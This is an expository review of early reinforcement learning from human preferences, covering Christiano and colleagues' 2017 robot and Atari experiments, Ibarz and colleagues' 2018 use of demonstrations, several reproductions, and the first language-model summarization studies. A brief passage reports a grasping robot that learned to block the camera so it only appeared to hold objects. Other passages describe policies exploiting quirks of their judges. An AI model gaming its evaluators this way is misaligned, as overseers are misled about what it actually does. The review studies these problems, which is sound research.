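The researchers trained agents on each task in three ways: on comparisons from people, on synthetic labels, and on the true reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. They graded every agent by the true reward, which the first two kinds of agent never received. They aimed to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with much less information, not to beat it.

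The program that gave the synthetic labels made no mistakes. People are less reliable, and Lee and colleagues later called such perfect answers unrealistic. Synthetic labels are still useful, because comparing their results with those from human labels gives some idea of how much people's mistakes and differences of opinion hurt performance.

| | Robot tasks | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 700, one run per task | 5,500, one run per game |
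| Synthetic labels | 350, 700 and 1,400, average of five runs | Several amounts, including 3,300 and 5,500, average of three runs |
| True reward | Average of five runs | Average of three runs |

The paper's Atari section gives the numbers of synthetic labels as 350, 700 and 1,400, the same as for the robots. This is almost certainly a mistake, because an Atari run collected 500 comparisons before the agent began to learn, and the section later discusses results with 3,300 synthetic labels.

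Contractors gave most of the human labels, but for Reacher and Cheetah, one of the paper's authors did the labelling because time was short.

Each result from human feedback comes from a single training run, and luck strongly affects reinforcement learning. Matthew Rahtz rebuilt the system independently and described the problem in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). After training an agent to move a dot to the centre of a square, Rahtz repeated the run three times with the same settings, and only one of the three worked. At that success rate, a single run would fail two times out of three, and three runs would all fail about 30% of the time. The 2017 system may have been more reliable, but one run per task is too few to tell.

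### Simulated robots

In five of the eight tasks (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant), a robot has to travel to the right. The other three are Reacher, which involves moving an arm to a target, Pendulum, which involves keeping a pole upright, and Double-pendulum, which involves balancing two linked poles on a cart. Christiano and colleagues included Pendulum because it was about as hard as the tasks in earlier research.

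With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched the average performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, but training was less stable and results varied more between runs. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward.

Human labels were usually only slightly less effective than synthetic ones. They ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient across tasks, so in the worst case 700 human comparisons were about as useful as 350 synthetic ones.

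Ant was an exception. Human labels did significantly better there, probably because labelers were told to prioritize standing upright, which helped more than the true reward's own bonus for staying upright.

These results are impressive for so few labels, but the rewards were simple quadratic formulas, with no terms more complicated than squares and products of two measurements. With ten measurements, such a formula has at most 66 coefficients, and for a running robot the main term is its speed to the right, so the reward model had little to learn. A reward for cleaning a table would be much harder to learn, and these results are little help in estimating how many comparisons it would take.

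### Why comparisons could beat the true reward

Training with 1,400 synthetic labels worked slightly better than training with the true reward. This is surprising because a program derived the labels from the true reward, so they can't contain any extra information about the task. When Christiano and colleagues submitted the paper to NIPS 2017, one reviewer argued that synthetic comparisons should do strictly worse and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

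The researchers' explanation was *reward shaping*, which means rewarding an agent for progress as well as for success. A robot that earns points only for reaching a doorway may wander for a long time before it earns any. If it also earns a little for every step towards the doorway, it learns much sooner which steps help.

Extra rewards can also teach the agent the wrong thing. For example, a robot that earns points for approaching the doorway but loses none for backing away could do both forever. One form of shaping avoids this problem. It gives every situation a rating Φ and adds

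γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, moving from a situation rated 3 to one rated 5 adds 2 points, and moving back takes them away again. If γ is below 1, the discounted additions over an endless run sum to −Φ(first situation), which the agent can't change. The best policy therefore stays the same but may be much easier to find.

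The ideal rating would be V, the reward that the best policy could still collect from a situation. In a task without chance, the best action would then earn 0 and any worse action less than 0, so the agent could choose well without looking ahead. Apart from discounting, these earnings are the negative of the regret that Knox and colleagues later used to explain people's choices.

Another NIPS reviewer similarly suggested that people might judge a clip partly by how promising the situation looks, so their comparisons would include some reward shaping. This could help explain why human labels did so well on Ant. It can't explain the result with synthetic labels, because the program that generated them compared clips only by their reward.

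In that case, the shaping would have to come from the reward model. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give positive rewards to any behaviour that usually precedes high reward. This is plausible, because a comparison raises the predicted reward of every step in the winning clip, including steps that were only preparation.

There are signs in Atari games that a learned reward can come before any points are scored. In Pong, hitting the ball earns no points, but Rahtz's reward model seemed to give a small reward for it, even though it had learned from synthetic labels. According to OpenAI, videos of agents trained on human feedback also show the predicted reward anticipating points in Pong and Breakout.

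The surprising result came from the simulated robots, but nobody showed that reward shaping caused it. Christiano and colleagues did not report how closely the learned rewards matched the true ones. The learned rewards were also on a different scale, and the agents trained on them received a small bonus for varied actions. Either difference could have improved their performance.

The first reviewer's objection isn't decisive either. More information guarantees a better result only if the learning algorithm uses it perfectly, and these algorithms don't.

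### Atari, game by game

The Atari games were harder than the robot tasks. The reward model for the robots received measurements of the robot's body, while the one for Atari received 28,224 pixel values and had to learn which of them mattered.

The method worked best in BeamRider and Pong, where agents trained with only 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to agents trained on the game score. In Seaquest and Q\*bert, agents trained with synthetic labels eventually performed nearly as well as those trained on the score, but took longer to learn.

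In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on synthetic labels never matched agents trained on the game's true reward, but they still improved substantially. They often passed the first level of Space Invaders, and they reached a score of 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

In most games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. The 5,500 human labels often gave results similar to 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the shortfall: people may have made mistakes, contractors who worked on the same run may have judged by different standards, and the pace of labelling was uneven.

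Q\*bert was the clearest failure. The agent trained on human labels never cleared the first level, although synthetic labels eventually worked well. The clips may have confused the human labelers, which would not have affected the synthetic labels because a program generated them from the game's score.

In DeepMind's blog post, Leike and colleagues wrote more harshly that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Q\*bert and Breakout. The Breakout scores of 20 and 50 came from synthetic labels, so this probably refers to the run with human labels. Labelers may have cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, as they did in the 2018 study.

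In Enduro, agents trained on human comparisons did better than those trained on synthetic labels or the game score. The player has to overtake other cars, which an agent moving at random rarely manages, so agents trained on the score or on synthetic labels struggled to start learning. People tended to prefer clips in which the car made any progress towards overtaking, so agents trained on their comparisons had something to learn from much earlier.

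The DeepMind post describes the Enduro results as superhuman. The paper more modestly compares them to those of deep Q-learning (DQN), an algorithm that had achieved similar results by learning from the game's ordinary score. Human labels thus made up for the trouble that the study's algorithm had exploring this game, but they didn't take the agent beyond what reinforcement learning could already achieve with the score.

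### A closer test of human and synthetic labels

The 2017 study had one human run per task, so it could give only a rough idea of how human labels compare with synthetic ones. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) called this and other early tests with people cursory and ran a more careful one. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, using 1,000 comparisons for each task. Fifty people judged every pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. The instructions for walking came from the 2017 study.

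The comparisons arrived in ten rounds, the last after 190,000 training steps, and training continued to 500,000 steps. The table gives the agents' average score over ten runs as a share of the score of an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Human labels, up to 190,000 steps | Synthetic labels, up to 190,000 steps | Human labels, after 190,000 steps | Synthetic labels, after 190,000 steps |
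|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 59% | 60% | 61% | 96% |
| Walk | 56% | 54% | 80% | 91% |
| Run | 40% | 42% | 53% | 60% |

Human and synthetic labels worked equally well up to the last round. After that round, the agents trained on synthetic labels performed better on every task, with the largest gap on standing.

Metcalf and colleagues also looked at the first round separately, because people and the program had judged the same clips in that round. Human labels led to better policies on all three tasks. On walking, the agent trained on human labels reached 87% of the true-reward agent's score, compared with 69% for synthetic labels.

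Their explanation is that people are good at telling a promising movement from random flailing but struggle to choose between two robots that are both doing nearly the right thing. A program that adds up rewards can still tell them apart. If this holds more generally, synthetic labels are a good substitute for people early in training, but later they make the method look better than it is.

The scores may also exaggerate the problem with human labels, because the benchmark's reward isn't always what people want. They can hide problems too: the robot that learned to "walk" from human labels scored fairly well, but it was running, with both feet off the ground at once.

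### Three behaviours without a score

For the three behaviours without a score, Christiano and colleagues kept the same settings as before.

In the best-known example, the simulated robot Hopper learned to consistently flip backwards, land upright and repeat the flip. Training took 900 comparisons, less than an hour of a person's time, and about 70 hours of simulated practice. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also made in under an hour.

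The third behaviour was to keep level with other cars in Enduro instead of overtaking them. After about 1,300 comparisons, the agent stayed almost exactly level with moving cars for a substantial part of the game, though changes in the background confused it. The labelling instructions for this version also allowed there to be no other cars around, so an agent could have satisfied them by staying away from traffic.

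These examples are weaker evidence than the benchmark results because the researchers chose the behaviours, gave all the comparisons and judged the outcome from videos. They reported no success rates, and no outside judges rated the videos. Anyone can see that the robot is doing a backflip, but a result described as "a substantial part of the game" is hard to compare with others.

OpenAI's hand-written backflip reward allows a rough comparison with learning from human labels. Writing it took more than twice as long as the labeling and produced a less elegant flip. The formula has no term for a clean landing, while a labeler can prefer the flip that lands well without having thought of landings beforehand. But this was a single attempt by a team that had developed the labeling method, and more work on the formula might have improved the flip.

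*PEBBLE* (2021) later reported a similar contrast with a benchmark's own reward. A simulated walker trained on the hand-written reward got the maximum score while using only one leg, but one trained with 200 comparisons from the researchers learned to walk on both.

Video can also mislead the people judging it. In another OpenAI experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help labelers judge depth.

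### Attempts to reproduce the results

OpenAI released RL-Teacher, a version of its system. According to OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback*, it includes a reward model, an example agent and a web page for labelers, and has fewer than 1,000 lines of code, excluding the learning algorithms. The release made the method easier for others to try, but it was not an independent test of the results.

Rahtz wrote a separate program to reproduce the work by OpenAI and DeepMind, and it succeeded on three tasks. Using synthetic labels, Rahtz trained one agent to move a dot and another to play Pong. Using human labels, Rahtz trained a third to keep level with other cars in Enduro. That training took about two and a half hours, including the labelling. Rahtz used a version of Enduro with a time limit so that the weather never changed, because changes in the background could have made the reward model's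 predictions less accurate.

The program left out several parts of the 2017 design. It used one reward network instead of three, picked clips at random and collected comparisons at a constant rate. It also had no correction for random answers and no penalty on large weights. These features can't be essential, at least on easy tasks.

Rahtz also questioned whether the Enduro reward model had learned anything that would carry over to new situations. A labeler who gives hundreds of comparisons covers nearly every position the car can have on the road, so the model may have only memorized which positions are good. Rahtz suggested testing this with a much simpler model that ranks the clips people have seen and gives each new clip the reward of the most similar ranked clip.

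Rahtz expected the project to take three months, but it took eight and cost about $850 in computing. For a couple of months, training kept failing even though the reward model predicted the labels well. The program was rescaling pixels and rewards incorrectly. Rahtz later fixed an error in the reward model's dropout, which stopped the agent from learning but did not change the model's accuracy. A reward model can therefore predict the comparisons accurately and still be useless for training.

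The program supports only the dot, Pong and Enduro. It doesn't test the robot results or the games in which the original system did badly.

*DIY RLHF* describes a version of the method, built by the software company AE Studio, that one person can run alone. Labelling, training the reward model and training the agent happen one at a time, so the person can take a break without causing problems. An agent learned to balance a pole on a cart after two rounds of these steps, in less than 30 minutes.

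The program did worse on Atari. In Pong, the agent guarded only the bottom half of the screen and lost every ball that came through the top half. In Donkey Kong, which was not among the 2017 games, the agent got stuck on the way to the first ladder. The developers believe more training would probably have helped, but they had built the program for teaching and did not train the agents further. These failures are therefore weak evidence against the original results.

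*PEBBLE* reports a larger test of the 2017 method, rebuilt with PPO in place of TRPO, on three simulated robots that had to run or walk, with ten runs for each. Even with 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did not match PPO trained on the true reward. In the 2017 results, agents trained with 700 labels had nearly matched those trained on the true reward, and agents trained with 1,400 had done slightly better.

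The later result suggests that the close match in 2017 depended partly on the choice of tasks and settings. It doesn't directly contradict the earlier results, because the tasks came from a different benchmark and the learning algorithm was different.

With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE's own method performed as well as its learning algorithm did when given the true reward. The main differences from the 2017 method are that the agent explores before any labelling and reuses old experience with updated rewards. The researchers also used it to teach Hopper a backflip, this time with only 50 human comparisons. As in 2017, the researchers made the comparisons themselves and presented the result as a video.

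## Adding demonstrations to comparisons in Atari, 2018

Ibarz and colleagues saw two weaknesses in the 2017 method. The first is that people can only compare behaviour the agent has already shown. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past ladders, a rope and a rolling skull to reach a key before scoring any points. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never gets that far, so people can't direct it to the key by comparing its clips. The second is that comparisons carry little information. Each conveys about one bit at most, so a labeler who makes 750 comparisons an hour, the rate the researchers assumed, conveys only a few hundred bits in that time.

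A recording of someone playing well helps with both problems. It shows the agent parts of the game it wouldn't find by chance. It also provides 54,000 choices among 18 moves per hour of play, though most of them are predictable. But an agent that only imitates can't do much better than its teacher, so the researchers had the agent imitate an expert first and then improve through comparisons.

### The training procedure

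Training went through five steps:

1. The policy learns to imitate an expert's recorded games (the *demonstrations*).
2. This policy plays the game, and labelers compare 500 pairs of clips of its play.
3. The reward model trains on these comparisons.
4. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, now with rewards from the reward model.
5. The policy plays on and learns from the predicted reward, while new comparisons keep updating the reward model.

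Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, had developed the learning algorithm, DQfD, for games with a known score. Its network estimates Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a in situation s and playing well afterwards. Ordinary Q-learning moves this estimate towards

r + γ × (highest Q in the next situation)

where r is the reward for the step and γ is the discount factor. This formula needs a reward for every recorded step, which is why the policy goes through the demonstrations twice. In the first round, the reward model is still untrained and its rewards are small random numbers.

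Q-learning alone would learn badly from demonstrations, because they contain only the moves that the expert chose. The network's estimates for all other moves would be arbitrary, and the formula would pick out the highest of them. DQfD therefore adds a second loss for each recorded step:

loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, expert's action)

In the 2018 study, m(a) is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other action. If the expert moved left and the network rates "left" at 2.5, "fire" at 3.0 and all other actions lower, the loss is 3.0 + 1 − 2.5 = 1.5. The loss reaches zero only when the network rates "left" at least 1 above every other action. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest rating, so it ends up copying the expert.

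The agent learns from a memory of past steps. It eventually discards its own old play but always keeps the demonstrations. Each time it draws a step from memory, it recalculates the reward with the current reward model, so old experience remains usable when the model changes.

In some runs, the researchers also used the demonstrations to train the reward model. The program paired each of the 1,000 agent clips in the first 500 pairs with a random clip from the demonstrations and labelled the demonstration as better. This produced 1,000 *automatic labels*, on the assumption that the expert always plays better than the early agent.

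### Nine games and four labelling schedules

Six of the nine games came from the 2017 study. The researchers left out Space Invaders because they had no demonstrations for it, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because these are hard to explore. Agents played for 50 million steps with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 labels, and runs with fewer labels in total also started with proportionally fewer. Most labels were synthetic, and each set-up had three runs. Contractors provided the labels for some runs with 6,800 and 3,400 labels, and these runs used no automatic labels.

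An expert game tester had recorded the demonstrations for Hester and colleagues, playing each game three to nine times. At fifteen steps a second, the recordings last from 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q\*bert. The tester's skill varied between games, and they lost at Pong by an average of eight points.

The table compares average scores. The two columns with comparisons show results with 6,800 synthetic labels. The imitation scores are only a rough guide because they come from Hester and colleagues, who trained their imitating agents somewhat differently.

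| Game | Game tester | Imitation only | Comparisons only | Comparisons, demonstrations and automatic labels | True reward and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 4 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | not given | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
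| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

### What the demonstrations added

Demonstrations helped most in games that are hard to explore. Agents without them made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and in Hero more comparisons didn't help unless the agent also had demonstrations. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. In most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference.

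Adding comparisons to imitation also helped a lot, though Ibarz and colleagues give different counts of the games in which it did. They report in the abstract that the method beat imitation in seven games, and in the discussion they link that number to about 1,000 comparisons. In the results section, they report that it beat imitation in every game except Private Eye, which makes eight, and that it did so on every schedule in six games. These statements are consistent if one game needed more than the smallest number of labels.

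In Private Eye, comparisons alone seriously damaged what the agent had learned by imitation. Automatic labels fixed this, and also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. They hurt performance in Breakout, where the best strategy is to dig a tunnel through the bricks so the ball bounces behind the wall. The tester never did this, so the labels favoured a weaker way of playing.

In Pong and Enduro, the agents beat the single human tester. The researchers call these results superhuman, but the tester was poor at Pong. The agents' average of 85 in Breakout was also slightly above the tester's best score of 79, although results varied a lot between runs. In the other six games, the agents scored well below the tester.

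### Comparison with the true reward

Agents that learned from the game's own score did better than agents trained on comparisons in seven of the nine games. The gap was largest in Seaquest, where the agents trained on comparisons never learned to surface, and it was also large in Breakout and Hero. In BeamRider, Enduro, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert, the agents trained on comparisons scored roughly 60 to 80% as high as those that learned from the game's score.

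Private Eye and Pong showed the opposite result, which Ibarz and colleagues don't explain. In Private Eye, the automatic labels may have taught the reward model to reward play that looks like the demonstrations, in a game where imitation alone already does as well as training on the true reward. The two sets of agents had somewhat different settings, so the smaller gaps in the table may not mean much.

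The researchers object that the comparison is unequal, because the 6,800 labels cover at most 340,000 of the 50 million steps, or under 1%, while the agents with the true reward received it at every step. They write that agents given the true reward on only 1% of steps would do very badly, but they report no results for this. One reviewer of Ibarz and colleagues' paper argued that training on the true reward was the proper comparison, because the synthetic labels come from the same score and might just help the agent reconstruct it.

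The method worked with two very different learning algorithms, but scores on individual games depended on the algorithm as well as the labels. Without demonstrations, the 2018 agents scored 1,600 in Enduro, where the 2017 agents had scored 0 with synthetic labels, but only 3,000 in BeamRider, where the 2017 agents had reached 10,000.

### How much human time demonstrations saved

Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance, counting both playing and labelling. At 750 labels an hour, 6,800 labels take about nine hours and 3,400 take four and a half, so even 84 minutes of play saves about three hours overall if it replaces half the labels. To compare games, the researchers rescaled scores so that random play counted as 0 and the best result from any set-up as 1. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons, the lowest score on any game was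 higher than the median score across games with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

Most of these hours are calculated rather than measured, because a program gave most of the labels. An hour of expert play also counts the same as an hour of labelling, although far fewer people can play Montezuma's Revenge well than can judge a clip of it.

The same reviewer asked whether people should spend their time giving more demonstrations instead of comparisons. Nobody tested this directly, but extra demonstrations of the same kind would probably have added little. Agents given half the demonstrations scored about as well as agents given all of them, and even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, brought a clear improvement.

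### When the expert plays badly

In Enduro, demonstrations made the agents play worse. The agents easily outplayed the tester, but the second loss kept pulling them back towards the tester's moves. More comparisons improved scores only for agents trained without demonstrations.

Rohin Shah pointed out in the Alignment Newsletter that the method gives priority to demonstrations when they conflict with comparisons. He found this surprising, since people are probably more reliable at judging play than at playing, and suggested detecting such conflicts and following the comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues had tried something simpler, phasing out the second loss during training. Scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the expert's guidance.

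Later researchers have mostly continued to use demonstrations first and comparisons second. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, call this the standard approach, and warn that an agent may forget or never use information that only the demonstrations contain. Their method extends the idea of automatic labels by ranking demonstrations above the agent's behaviour throughout training, not just at the beginning, and trains the reward model on these rankings and the comparisons together. With limited feedback, it clearly outperformed a baseline that first inferred a reward from demonstrations and then refined it with comparisons. All the feedback was synthetic, and the demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, so the tests don't show what happens when a human expert plays badly.

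*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) used a similar idea to teach a language model one person's writing style. The method takes fewer than ten examples of the person's writing and labels each as better than anything the model writes. It also ranks the model's newer texts above its older ones. In a direct test against learning from comparisons, the method needed about a tenth as many examples. That figure doesn't account for time, and writing an email takes longer than choosing between two.

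### When human guidance trapped the agent

Human labels worked about as well as synthetic ones in most games. They did better only in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong, the agent needed very few synthetic labels, but with human labels it kept improving as it received more.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute much of the problem to labelers trying to shape the reward. For example, labelers punished deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, which made the agent passive, and favoured hitting the ball over scoring points in Pong and Breakout.

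In games that are hard to explore, where shaping by human feedback might be expected to help most, labelers preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. These preferences created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

Shaping had helped Christiano and colleagues in 2017, in both Ant and Enduro. It may have worked better in Enduro than in Montezuma's Revenge because an agent can't make much progress towards other cars without also overtaking them, whereas in Montezuma's Revenge it can avoid death by standing still.

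People's feedback can also depend on what they have come to expect from the agent. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest path that avoided certain squares. The dog performed badly, passably or well in the first two rounds, and always passably in the third. Its first step in the third round was the same in every case, but on a scale from −50 to 50, people gave that step an average of +10 if the dog had been bad before, −18 if it had been passable and −11 if it had been good. An agent that treats such feedback as a fixed reward may keep pursuing behaviour that people praised only because it was an improvement.

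Comparing two clips probably reduces this problem, because labelers judge the clips against each other rather than against their own expectations. Labelers are still tempted to reward promising steps, though. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) leaves open which form or combination of feedback is best for each kind of task. In the Atari games, demonstrations guided exploration more consistently than people's attempts at shaping.

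### Ideas that did not work

Ibarz and colleagues also listed ideas they had tried without success, many of them meant to get more out of the few thousand labels. Besides reusing layers from a network trained on photographs, they tried semi-supervised training, which also uses the many unlabelled screens the agent sees. This made training less stable and barely reduced the number of labels needed. The researchers didn't know whether the technique was unsuited to Atari images or to learning rewards in general.

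Having labelers compare two clips from the demonstrations made no difference, although it should have given the reward model data from more of the game. Including the agent's action in the reward model's input didn't help either. The researchers also tried learning algorithms that predict a range of possible future rewards instead of an average, hoping these would be less sensitive to the size of the rewards, but couldn't get training to run stably. Sharing layers between the policy and the reward model caused similar instability.

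They discovered another weakness by accident. The program blacked out the score on the screen, but in slightly different places in the demonstrations and in the agent's own games. This small mismatch reduced the agent's score to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. Adding noise and stronger regularization to make the agent less sensitive to such differences made it play significantly worse.

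## Training language models on comparisons, from style to summaries

The simulated robots and Atari agents began training with random behaviour, while the text studies began with language models that could already write. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Stiennon and colleagues used models built like its successor, GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Training on comparisons only had to make some of the texts a model could write more likely than others, because the model had already learned grammar and vocabulary.

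A text policy also gets rewards less often, because it receives one score for a whole continuation or summary. The learning algorithm relies on the network that predicts future reward to work out which tokens contributed to the score. Both studies set the discount factor to 1, so the score counts in full for every token.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues tried several times, without success, to use one network as both the policy and the reward model. The two started as copies of the same language model, and combining them would have saved computation and might have made the reward model harder to exploit. But there were at most 60,000 labels for the reward model, compared with 2 million texts for the policy. To stay good at both tasks, the network had to go over the same labels many times, and it overfit.

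### Happier and more descriptive stories

For the style tasks, the policy read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and continued the passage for up to 24 more. The researchers first trained GPT-2 on a large collection of books, so the policy wrote like fiction from the start. The program cut each continuation off at a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens. During training, a continuation with no full stop in that range got a fixed low score. This is a crude way to find the end of a sentence, but it spared labelers from judging unfinished ones.

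The researchers also tested the method with a program in place of people. It answered each question by picking the continuation rated most positive by the classifier trained on Amazon reviews. With 20,000 to 60,000 such answers, a small policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores.

The researchers then trained a policy for each style on 5,000 comparisons from real labelers. Each policy wrote continuations for 1,024 new passages, and three labelers compared each continuation with one from the original model. The majority preferred the trained policy 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description.

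They also preferred the happy policy to one trained on the review classifier, by 77% to 23%. The classifier had learned to recognize satisfied customers, which probably differs from recognizing a happy turn in a story. The result supports collecting human judgments even when an existing classifier seems to measure the right thing.

In one published example, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying papers. The original model mostly continues with routine dialogue, while the constable smiles in all three of the trained policy's continuations. In an example for description, the original model answers a question about whether a road is safe with "There were no signs of anyone." The policy trained for description writes "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight."

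These results show that the policy learned what labelers were looking for, but not that it wrote better fiction, since the labelers judged only one quality. The labelers also came from the same workforce that supplied the training labels. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" because a policy can learn to exploit quirks in how its judges work. This problem was probably minor for the style tasks, where a happy sentence is easy to recognize, but it became serious for summaries.

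Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reports a reproduction of the style experiments with new code, which produced nearly the same learning curves as OpenAI's original code. Part of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted, so the developers substituted similar data when running both programs. The match shows that the published procedure can be reimplemented, but it is weaker evidence about quality than new human judgements would be.

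### Summaries that copied the source

For summarization, the program added "TL;DR:" to the end of a Reddit post or news article, and the policy then generated up to 75 tokens. The articles came from CNN/Daily Mail, a standard dataset of news stories paired with their published highlights. Training for the main policies used 60,000 comparisons, collected as training progressed, and no human-written summaries.

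The researchers compared this policy with several alternatives on 1,024 posts and 1,024 articles, again taking the majority vote of three labelers. The table shows how often the policy won.

| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised baseline | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised baseline, then trained on 60,000 comparisons | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
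| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

The policy trained by Ziegler and colleagues beat human-written summaries 96% of the time, but they considered the result worrying because the policy had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, although nothing in its design encouraged copying. It still lost to a program that printed the first three sentences of the text.

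The policy copied selectively. Its summaries began with the first three words of the source for 28% of all Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of posts that opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". On news articles, the rate was 78% overall and 1.4% for articles with an introductory label before a colon. The researchers therefore called their policies "smart copiers". However, the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the comparisons may not have taught the policy to skip them.

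Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccurate summaries but didn't mention copying. The original model sometimes copied, and because those summaries were accurate, training reinforced the copying.

The researchers checked accuracy themselves on 30 Reddit posts and 30 articles. The copying policy made only statements supported by the source in 26 summaries of posts and 29 of articles. The counts were 8 and 19 for the supervised baseline, and 6 and 6 for the original model. The supervised baseline often paraphrased badly, for example by swapping people's names or combining sentences that didn't belong together. These samples are small, but the gap on Reddit posts is too wide to be chance. A reader who cares about accuracy could reasonably prefer the copying policy to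 the other models.

The other explanation is that some labelers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues thought something like this must have happened, because accuracy alone doesn't explain why labelers so strongly preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Labelers preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the human-written summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles.

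The 2020 study makes labeler laziness a less convincing explanation for the news results. Its carefully trained labelers also preferred the first three sentences of news articles to human-written summaries, giving the sentences an average of 6.23 out of 7 and the summaries 5.54. The sentences were about 50% longer than the summaries, but their estimated score after adjusting for length was still 5.68.

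Stiennon and colleagues then reviewed 143 of these comparisons. In 20 of them, labelers had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher than the human-written summaries. Thirteen of those 20 summaries left out a key point, and ten included information that wasn't in the article. The human-written summaries were often meant for someone who had already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. The researchers concluded that their labelers' judgements were reasonable.

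The earlier labelers' preference for copying is harder to defend on Reddit than on news, because simple copying did poorly on Reddit with the 2020 labelers. The human-written summaries may explain part of this difference, since the 2020 study removed very short ones, which were usually bad. Still, the difference is better evidence of careless labelling than anything in the news results.

### When imitation came first

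Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy that started from the supervised baseline instead of the original GPT-2. It copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. It had the best ROUGE scores of their models on both datasets, while the policy trained only on comparisons scored below the supervised baseline.

Labelers nevertheless preferred the policy that copied, by 80% to 20% on Reddit. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the alternative in 2019 was a policy that often made things up. Only 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of its 30 news summaries were free of unsupported statements, hardly better than the supervised baseline it started from.

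### A concurrent study of news summaries

A German and Israeli group worked on a similar idea at the same time. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) learned a reward from existing ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Five people had rated each summary. The researchers turned these ratings into comparisons and fitted the reward to them with the same Bradley–Terry formula as the OpenAI studies.

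They first checked whether ROUGE could separate good summaries of the same article from bad ones, and found that it mostly couldn't. Its correlation with people's ratings was below 0.3, and more than half of the summaries it identified as good were not. A small network on top of BERT, a pretrained language model, reached a correlation of about 0.5 without using the human-written summary. Training the network to match the order of the ratings worked slightly better than training it to predict the ratings themselves.

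The researchers then used the learned reward in two summarization systems. One builds summaries by selecting sentences from the article. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles at 2.52 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.27 for the better of two existing systems. The other system selects sentences and then rephrases them. Three people rated its summaries of 20 articles at 2.20 on average when it was trained on the learned reward, compared with 1.75 when it was trained on ROUGE.

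The second test is more informative because it compares two rewards within the same system, whereas in the first the researchers had also added a hand-set bonus for choosing any of the article's opening sentences. Both tests were very small, but they suggest that even a few thousand human ratings can provide a better reward than ROUGE.

The rephrased summaries received lower ratings than the copied ones, although different people rated each set. Böhm and colleagues think factual errors may be one reason. In one article, the boxer Manny Pacquiao promises to be on time after Floyd Mayweather was late for a workout, but the summary says Mayweather made the promise. Copying the sentence would have avoided this mistake.

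### Changes for the 2020 study

Besides collecting comparisons in batches and training labelers more carefully, Stiennon and colleagues used larger models and started every policy from a supervised baseline.

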